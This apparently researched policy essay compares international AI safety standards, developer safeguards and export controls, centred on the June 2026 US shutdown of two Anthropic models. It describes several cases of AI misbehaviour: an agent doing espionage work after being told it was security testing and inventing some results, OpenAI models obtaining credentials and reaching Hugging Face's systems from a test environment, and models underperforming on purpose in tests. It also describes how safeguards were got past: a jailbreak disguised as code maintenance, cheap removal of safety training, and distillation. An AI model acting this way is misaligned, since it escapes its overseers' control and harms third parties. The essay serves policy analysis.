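# International AI safety standards and national access controls as responses to frontier AI risk

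## The three responses and how to compare them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single model can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The same abilities that help a bank find security holes in its network also help a thief find them. When a frontier model turns out to be dangerous when some people use it, a government has three main ways to respond. It can agree on a rule with other states, so that developers in many countries face the same test. It can also require the developer to fix the system, or restrict who may use the model.

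An international standard is a rule or test agreed across borders, and it may be binding or voluntary. A fix is a safeguard, meaning any measure built into or around an AI system to prevent harmful behaviour. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, monitor how customers use them, and add safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. An access restriction is a government measure that limits who may obtain or use a model, its inner workings or the chips that run it. The usual legal tool is export control, which requires a government licence to transfer listed goods, software or technology to foreigners. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from two new models made by the American company Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic then shut off access to them for everyone.

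### Holding a model and using one

Much depends on how people get access to a model. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer lets anyone download. Most people have hosted access, which means they type into a website or app, or connect their own software through a programming interface (API), while the model stays on the provider's servers.

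Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list the controls a provider has over a model it hosts: it can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect odd activity, revoke accounts, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, and withdraw the model altogether. Once somebody downloads the weights, the developer loses all these controls over that copy. Governments lose control too, because they cannot withdraw a file stored on thousands of private machines. To stop a hosted model, a state only has to reach one company, and Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, conclude that an administrative order can now withdraw such a model at any time.

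Safeguards have the same problem. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. People can also strip protections from some hosted models by retraining them through the provider's interface, but then the provider can notice and close the account.

This contrast has limits. Hosted models are vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour at once. Open-weight models can be downloaded, but the largest ones need substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper, written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, argues that this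 concentrates the danger at the frontier among well-resourced actors. If that is right, controlling access to chips would still reduce the risk somewhat after control over the weights is lost.

### Three kinds of risk

The simplest danger is misuse, where a person gets a model to help with something harmful. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent to spy on roughly thirty organisations. The operators got the model to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive security testing. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the model then carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, though only a few of the intrusions succeeded and it invented some of its results. Refusals, monitoring and limits on who may hold an account are all meant to stop this kind of misuse.

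Theft and copying are a separate problem because they can put a model's abilities outside the developer's control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, notes that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, which makes its weights worth stealing. As of December 2025 the experts knew of no confirmed public case of such theft, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. A rival can also copy much of what a model does without its weights, through distillation. This means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have done it with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot advance the frontier, since it needs a stronger model to learn from, but it does spread abilities that another developer paid to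 create. Theft and distillation need separate defences, because data-centre security does not prevent distillation and account limits do not prevent theft of the weights.

A model can also act against its developer's intentions without a malicious user. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what the company believed was an isolated test environment, had obtained credentials, found an unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. The incident belongs in this category because OpenAI did not intend it, whatever explains the models' behaviour. Woodward and Rogoyski fairly object to the many headlines saying the models had "gone rogue". They argue that the models pursued the task OpenAI had set them, and that the failure lay with the people who had lowered the safeguards and not properly sealed the environment.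 Rules about which customers may use a model would not have helped, because no customer was using these models.

### One model from training to open release

All three responses can apply from the training stage. Training a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, so a state that controls the supply of chips can hold back a foreign developer before any dangerous model exists. Shared rules can depend on the size of the training run. The European Union's AI Act, which applies across its member states, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can also build in safeguards at this stage through refusal training and the choice of data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing harmful material from the training data can be ten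 times as effective against later malicious retraining as defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities.

Next the company puts the model to use internally, a stage that arguably deserves more outside attention than it gets. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and internal systems with permission to read private code or launch new training runs. So safeguards are often weakest where the model has the most freedom to act. Outsiders see almost none of this. California and New York require developers to file summaries of the risks from internal use, but Kwon and Casper find no independent check on what the companies write. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a common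 list of what developers should report: the model's capabilities, its uses, the safety measures and who oversees them. If agreed, such a list could become a standard. Access restrictions can also apply within the company, because US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". The June 2026 order therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

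Many developers then give a small group of selected users access to the model. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from the British defence think tank, traces this practice to 2019, when OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages to give people time to assess it. The current form is trusted access, which gives vetted users a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets. Cybersecurity firms are typical recipients, since they can use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers have it. The developer's safeguard is largely its choice of customers, and a government can take over that choice or ask for access first. A US executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary government preview of models above a classified threshold, ahead of every other partner, while the EU's AI Office can require access under powers set out in published law. In RUSI's view, these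 arrangements lack a shared standard for who gets access and on what terms. The EU's code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but does not define the phrase.

When a model is released publicly through a website or API, the number of users rises from dozens of organisations to millions of people, and the provider's controls matter most. The provider can monitor for abuse and fix a weakness for all users at once. Anthropic could see the 2025 espionage campaign because it ran through the company's own service. A standard can set the tests a model must pass before public release, and a state can still order the service closed to some or all users.

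Some developers go further and publish the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the critical boundary at this step because it cannot be reversed. Websites can take a model down, which stops casual users, but determined ones will find a copy elsewhere. Corrections reach only those who choose to install them. Standards and safeguards must therefore achieve most of their effect before the weights are published, and the time for that may be short. When the Chinese developer Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, it promised the full weights by 27 July. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), two government bodies that test frontier models, published a joint assessment of the model on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline. They found,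 among other things, that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

Open release can still be justified. Researchers can inspect an open model in ways they can't inspect a hosted one, hospitals can run it without sending patient data to an outside party, and speakers of small languages can adapt it for their own use. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set the triggers for testing more cautiously before an open release, because they can't correct mistakes afterward. Developers never choose to release many of their models openly, but theft could put a model beyond its developer's control at any earlier stage, and the thief would have no reason to keep the safeguards on.

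### Speed, reach and enforceability

A comparison needs yardsticks, and three do most of the work.

Speed is the time from recognising a risk to a measure taking effect. The June order took effect the day it was sent, whereas Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, complains that Congress can take several years to act, during which a model can go from toy to strategic asset. Amodei runs Anthropic and has a stake in what Congress does, but few people would dispute the timing. Faster is not always better, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may impose something useless or harmful, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed.

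Reach is the range of models, people and risks that a measure covers. An order to one American company may bind that company's customers all over the world without covering a comparable model from another country. The Hugging Face case showed that reach across risks matters as much as reach across borders.

Enforceability depends on whether anyone would detect a breach and whether the breach would leave the violator worse off than complying. Drivers pay for parking, for example, when a warden checks and the fine exceeds the fee. With AI, undetected breaches are a more common problem than weak penalties. A government can forbid foreigners to use a model, but an account holder's nationality is hard to establish, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that Anthropic could not separate foreign from American users at short notice.

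These qualities conflict, partly because of who writes the rules. Toh and Jain observe that developers can classify their own models quickly but without independent verification, while regulators who set thresholds in law have authority but act slowly and make only coarse distinctions. They would have independent evaluation bodies classify models, using common criteria published by an international organisation.

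### Mixtures, and what should come first

A government can use all three responses at once, and most people who write on the subject want it to. Amodei, whose company was subject to the June order, still wants the state to have the power to block or reverse a model's release. He would limit that power to four dangers (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the others) and make it depend on mandatory testing by a qualified third party. Anthropic also partly credits US export controls for democracies' lead over China in computing power. Those controls restrict its Chinese rivals, so supporting them requires little sacrifice from Anthropic. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, calls for complementary national and international standards, with the United States in the lead.

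The three responses disagree about what to do first. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, would start with an American review agency and purpose-built emergency powers, then work towards mutual recognition with allies. RUSI sees reasonable arguments for graded access but worries about controls introduced before the criteria are agreed, because each company must then bargain with its government alone. Woodward and Rogoyski think regulators focus too much on the terms of public release. They attribute a large share of the near-term danger to how organisations deploy and contain the models they already have, which any organisation can start to address without waiting for a treaty or an export licence.

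## The June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's two newest models lasted 18 days. It was the first time Washington had used export law against a commercial AI product rather than hardware, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters, note that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and that the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

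### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's fullest account of the affair, Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's trusted-access programme for defensive cybersecurity.

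Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered the model too disruptive for any existing safeguards and had let only a handful of organisations use it, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Kahn's *‘Fix this code’* (2026) reports that Mythos was also the first model to complete both of the "test ranges" that the UK's AISI uses to measure hacking ability. The safeguards that kept Fable 5's users away from those abilities were therefore very important.

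Anthropic relied heavily on safety classifiers, which it set to block plainly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of working attacks, and ambiguous ones that might come from a defender. Because classifiers make mistakes, it also had them block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers should reach only material in the margin, and should need a much better jailbreak to reach the dangerous material. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, knowing that it would annoy people with legitimate questions.

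Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the company worked with the US government, AISI and private testers, who attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still thought that narrow jailbreaks were unavoidable and that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually. It relied on monitoring to catch what the classifiers missed, and it kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate. Developers and governments had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak must be before a model should be withdrawn, and Anthropic began drafting one with other companies only after the shutdown.

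### From Amazon's report to a worldwide shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that supplies much of its computing, found a way to get Fable 5 to do security work that its safeguards were supposed to block. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to share the findings. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next day from unnamed sources on both sides. At least five other companies contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that it did not describe.

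At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes such letters as a way to impose a licence requirement on a company immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation needs. The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

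He did cite legal grounds. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two. The first is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets the department require a licence where an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the first power, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lawyers doubted that using a model on its provider's own servers counts as an export.

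The letter did not bar Americans, but they lost access too. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply immediately only by disabling both models for everyone. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m., three days after its release. Anthropic's other models stayed available. AISI lost access in the middle of its evaluation. Rozenshtein points out that a control that covers the company's foreign employees could deny access to the researchers who might repair a safeguard.

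### Two accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official and by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, published the administration's side on Saturday 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had broken through the guardrails between the consumer model and the full hacking abilities of Mythos, and that Amodei had declined the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, the government imposed the export control reluctantly, as a last step, and wanted to lift it once Anthropic repaired the flaw. He insisted that a bypass enabling the operation of a cyberweapon was serious, and he denied any link with the Pentagon dispute. His account is at least partly second-hand, since he opens the post by saying that he has talked to people inside and outside government and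 is setting out what he believes to be true (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026).

Anthropic did not deny that the researchers had got past the safeguards. In its statement of 12 June, it called the bypass narrow and the results minor, saying the researchers had found a few simple software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without any bypass. It argued that withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people on such grounds would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard were applied to every company. Its fuller account of 30 June added that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

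By then Anthropic had run the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic tried the single exploit demonstration on eight models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them succeeded. The company concluded that the bypass had exposed routine defensive work within the safety margin and none of the abilities unique to Mythos.

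These tests come from an interested party. They show that what came out of Fable 5 was ordinary, but they can't show what the same method would have produced against harder targets. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 can find the same flaws, because its filters aren't holding back anything worse. Sacks was judging the bypass by the capabilities that the safeguards were holding back, while Anthropic judged it by the output that got through.

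Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appears to be the only outside expert to have seen the report. By her account, the researchers gave the models code with known or deliberately planted flaws and framed the task as ordinary maintenance. They then needed several manual steps to turn the answers into test scripts. She does not accept that this was a bypass, because defenders must be able to find a flaw, repair it and confirm that the repair works. She concludes that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would only make the model worse for defence.

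Moussouris's account calls for some caution because Anthropic chose her as its reviewer, but it is far more specific than any from the government's side. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter that also asked Lutnick to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models are very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" at it. The letter is good evidence about what other models can do but weaker evidence about this bypass, because by Moussouris's account her colleagues had not read the report.

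Anthropic has been accused of refusing both to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and to repair the flaw. The first accusation is fairly well supported. An official told Axios that the company had refused to withdraw the model, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted such requests. The second accusation rests on Sacks and on an unnamed source, who told Axios that the order "would have never happened" had Anthropic fixed the problem or paused access. In its statements of 12 and 30 June, the company neither confirmed nor denied turning down a repair. It could hardly have completed one in the 90 minutes its own source describes. However, Anthropic had apparently already sent Moussouris the Amazon report, so it seems to have known more that Friday than the complaint about an undescribed threat suggests.

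The public evidence favors Anthropic's account of how serious the bypass was. Nobody has published an example of the technique getting Fable 5 to produce something that weaker models could not. The government still had a fair reason to ask questions, because a simple method had got past the company's strongest safeguards within days of launch. That would have justified urgent testing, but it is much harder to see how it justified shutting out every foreign user before the testing was done.

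### How access came back

Talks began immediately. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, in Washington on Monday 15 June, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the two sides were meeting almost every day. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, said that the order concerned one model but raised questions for the whole American AI industry.

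On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) quotes his second letter, which removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bove puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained restricted, although it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. This makes sense only if the government trusted a short list of known users more than the classifiers. Lutnick wrote that suitable safeguards were now in place and reserved the right to change the list at any time.

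Fable 5's return depended on a new classifier, which Anthropic trained while working with the government. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The 99% figure covers only this technique, so it is weak evidence of how well Fable 5 would resist a new one.

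Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though its announcement gives no figure. Moussouris was therefore right that blocking the behaviour would hurt ordinary users, but wrong if she meant that Anthropic could not block it. She had not changed her mind by 2 July, when she wrote that Fable 5 was back but that "we're still slowing down defenders".

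CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that both sets are "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards whose supposed failure led to the order. But Anthropic reported this judgement in a post announcing a settlement, and CAISI could have held it while still wanting the particular gap closed.

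The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. According to a letter that Reuters saw, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

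In its own announcement, Anthropic promised to let government partners test any model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the model's safeguards, before releasing it broadly. Anthropic staff will work alongside the testers. The company will also notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds in response. It promised computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and help developing a shared voluntary industry standard. Some of these commitments extended nearly two years of earlier cooperation on testing.

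Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. The approved American organisations had Mythos 5 again, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for the other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones.

### The Legion lawsuit

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington. Legion had built its platform on Anthropic's models. It is an American company, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that it could not regain ground lost to competitors during the suspension. It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary order against enforcement in the meantime. Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

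Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* adds the argument that no existing category of controlled goods or technology covers access to a model hosted in the cloud.

Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm. Shutzer, one of the firm's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The court never ruled on that question, and the same could easily happen again. A government that lifts a restriction within three weeks will usually do so before a court can rule, and the customer then has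 little reason to keep paying lawyers.

### What remains unknown

The most basic gap is the Amazon report, which the public knows only through Anthropic, Moussouris and officials, who describe it very differently. Kahn found it unclear why Amazon had tested Fable 5's safeguards and when it first told Anthropic the results. The timing matters because security researchers normally give a company a chance to fix a flaw before they tell others about it. It is also unclear what the other five or more companies told officials, or whether they had evidence of their own.

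The government may also have had a reason that it did not give Anthropic. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor cited a person familiar with the matter who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and feared the group might copy the model through distillation. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak, and that it blocks use of its products from inside China. However, unauthorised outsiders had used information from a data breach to reach the restricted Mythos model in April. The suspicion would fit the letter's reference to foreign military intelligence better than the Amazon report does, but no public evidence confirms it. If the suspicion was correct, a better classifier on Fable 5 would not have addressed the government's concern about Mythos.

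It is also unclear who in government assessed the danger. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was CAISI's function. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, which he said the law did not require. CAISI therefore probably made the assessment, yet Anthropic says CAISI praised the original safeguards. Both can be true if CAISI examined the bypass only after the order, or if its concern was something other than the safeguards. Neither Kessler nor Anthropic has said which explanation is correct.

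The terms of the settlement are also only partly public. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the details of Anthropic's commitments remain undisclosed. The firm had represented Legion and so had an interest in criticising the outcome. It reads Lutnick's letter as containing no criteria for restoring the controls and promising Anthropic no notice, hearing or appeal if the department restores them.

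## The case for shared international standards

In June, Anthropic and the Commerce Department had no agreed test of whether Fable 5 was safe enough to stay online, and the settlement did not provide one. Supporters of shared international standards expect similar disputes between other governments and developers until states agree on tests in advance. They also want the tests to be the same everywhere.

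### Why one country's rules may not be enough

An attacker in one country can use a model hosted in a second to hack a hospital in a third, whose government has no authority over the attacker or the developer. As UN Secretary-General, António Guterres told a summit in Barbados on 23 November that solutions "must be as borderless as the risks we face", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). His host, Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley, agreed in an interview that an AI lab should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should be able to cut off the lab's models in an emergency. She wanted that power to be a condition of sale. Barbados buys too little AI to impose such terms alone, but a developer would find them much harder to refuse if fifty countries asked for them.

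British Prime Minister Andy Burnham worries most about loss of control. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he warns of a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction, in ways that people can't fully understand or be sure of controlling. He had spoken to Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier, and AISI had briefed him on the growing risks. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he told Parliament self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months". If he is right, Britain can't protect itself by regulating only domestic developers, since few frontier models are built there.

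A state that acts alone may also just move the risk elsewhere. While Fable 5 was offline in June, anyone who wanted the results in Amazon's report could get them from several other models, at least one of them Chinese. Developers can also respond to a country's strict rules by not releasing a model there. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the European Union, complaining that regulation there was unpredictable, and released it elsewhere. This denied Europeans a product without making the model safer for anyone else. It is much less certain how often developers would move their training or headquarters to escape a rule, because chips, power and skilled staff are hard to move.

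An older argument concerns competition. CMS Law-Now's *A roadmap to a resilient AI ecosystem* (2023) summarises a British policy briefing which warned that "arms-racing dynamics" push developers to take larger risks to stay ahead of their rivals. Suppose that two companies could each spend three more months testing a model. If only one does, the other takes its customers. Both might prefer that both test, but neither wants to go first. Under a rule that binds both, neither loses customers to the other by testing, so the rule costs each of them less than it would cost a company that followed it alone.

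Some evidence fits this account. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that some executives with ties to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX want the industry to slow down, whereas the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. Companies that call for a slowdown while still releasing models are behaving as the argument predicts. But a leading company that wanted rules to burden smaller rivals might also call for a slowdown, so the statements alone prove little. Competition also does not always stop a company from holding back alone. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public for almost three months because it thought the safeguards were too weak. Still, it is hard to see a company doing this for years while its rivals sell comparable models.

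Guterres also argues for shared standards on the basis of who writes the rules. He said that 111 of the countries at the UN's July meeting on AI had never before taken part in any discussion on the subject. Who takes part affects safety as well as fairness. A UN scientific panel found that AI models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. Testers in San Francisco or London are unlikely to discover how a model answers a dangerous question in Bajan.

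Burnham has therefore decided that Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, although members of Parliament want stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order makes sense if a British law would mainly move the risk to other countries. But most international standards take effect through national law, so a government without an AI law has little means of applying them.

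### How a standard comes to bind

"Standard" covers several quite different documents, and people who call for one often don't specify which they mean.

Technical standards are the most familiar kind of international standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) bring together national standards bodies, whose experts draft shared specifications for everything from screw threads to information security. Their main AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, dates from 2023 and describes how an organisation should manage AI, including how to assign responsibility, assess risks, keep records and correct mistakes. Private auditors certify organisations that comply. Compliance with ISO and IEC standards is voluntary unless a customer writes them into a contract or a legislature writes them into law. World Trade Organization rules encourage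 legislatures to do this by requiring members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist and would work.

Standards are more closely tied to law in Europe. The European Commission can ask two regional standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a "harmonised" standard for a particular law. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers. A company that doesn't follow the standard has to prove compliance another way, which is usually slower and riskier. CEN and CENELEC's work on the AI Act has focused on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and medical devices. The Commission has relied on a code of practice for frontier models.

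The EU's AI Act is binding on any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. If the model poses systemic risk, its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act describes these duties in only a few lines, so the code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives detailed instructions for meeting them. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both must still meet the Act's requirements.

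That chapter is the closest thing in force to a detailed rulebook for frontier models. A signer writes a safety framework that sets out how it will decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. It must always examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. It sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model and protects the model's weights from theft. The deadline for first reporting a serious incident depends on the harm, from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for serious damage to someone's health. The theft of a model's weights must be reported within five days.

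Developers have no legal duty to act on the results of joint testing by government institutes. CAISI and AISI belong to a group of such institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members have run the same tests on the same models to see whether they get the same results. The institutes' influence comes from their credibility. A small country without a testing institute can rely on a result from one it trusts, and a company has trouble dismissing a finding that several governments share. CAISI and AISI's assessment of Kimi K3 in July relied on this credibility, since neither body had any power over its developer, Moonshot.

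Finally, there are political declarations, in which governments or companies sign promises that no court will enforce. Some of these promises later become legal requirements. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu (now Z.AI), promised to publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Fourteen months later, the EU code made a written safety framework part of complying with European law, and California has since passed a law requiring large developers to publish one. The declaration did not cause these laws by itself, but it gave legislators a practice that companies had already called reasonable.

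### What each would require before a release

The differences are clearest in one hypothetical case. A developer has finished a model that may be able to find and exploit software flaws without help, and wants to release it next month.

Under the EU code, the developer must test for this ability because cyberattack is one of the four listed dangers. It must use up-to-date methods, and its testers must try to draw out the model's full abilities with at least as much skill as a realistic attacker would have, while guarding against a model that deliberately does badly in tests. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, so a release next month would leave little time to spare. Independent outsiders must test the model too, unless it is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched for qualified testers and found none. The code sets out most of this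 process in detail but lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable, using risk levels it defines before testing. If the results show an unacceptable risk, the developer may not go ahead until it has reduced that risk. The AI Office should normally have the report by the time of release.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires much less of this particular model. The developer needs a documented process for assessing risks and checking that its systems work as intended, and an auditor confirms that the process exists and that staff follow it. The standard contains no hacking test and does not require an outsider to run one. A company could decide that a test was unnecessary and still keep its certificate, provided it reached the decision properly and documented it. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, but neither side could use it to support its argument in June 2026.

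The Paris Call of November 2026 is the most recent declaration that covers such testing. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text. Developers who signed it commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to supporting evaluation by qualified independent testers "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration lists no particular tests and does not require testing to be finished before release. The signers also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. This commits them to following the Act in the EU, but to very little so far in Britain, which has no dedicated AI law.

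The EU code, the most demanding of these texts, covers only one market, while the texts open to the whole world leave most choices to the developer. Even the EU code would probably not have prevented the June dispute. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 heavily before release, with help from two governments and private testers. The dispute arose after release, over how serious a bypass must be before a developer has to withdraw a model, and none of the three documents sets a numerical threshold for that. The measure of jailbreak severity that Anthropic began drafting with other companies would be a narrower standard than any of them, but it would have been more useful in June.

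### The agreements and proposals of 2026

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July, five days after Fable 5 came back online. Every country had a seat, according to NewKerala's *UN Chief* (2026). Delegates, companies and academics spent two days discussing risks, human oversight and unequal access to AI. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as his priorities, and that the UN's scientific panel warned in a preliminary report that safeguards were failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities. The Dialogue has the widest membership of the year's efforts but the least content, and taking part committed a country to nothing.

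French President Emmanuel Macron gathered a smaller group in Paris on 9 November. About 50 people joined in person or online, including heads of government, researchers and the leaders of major AI labs, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. In the resulting Paris Call, developers commit to having a way to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, which Kwon and Casper found almost hidden from outsiders. Signers agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a common format and to build a public collection of testing methods. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

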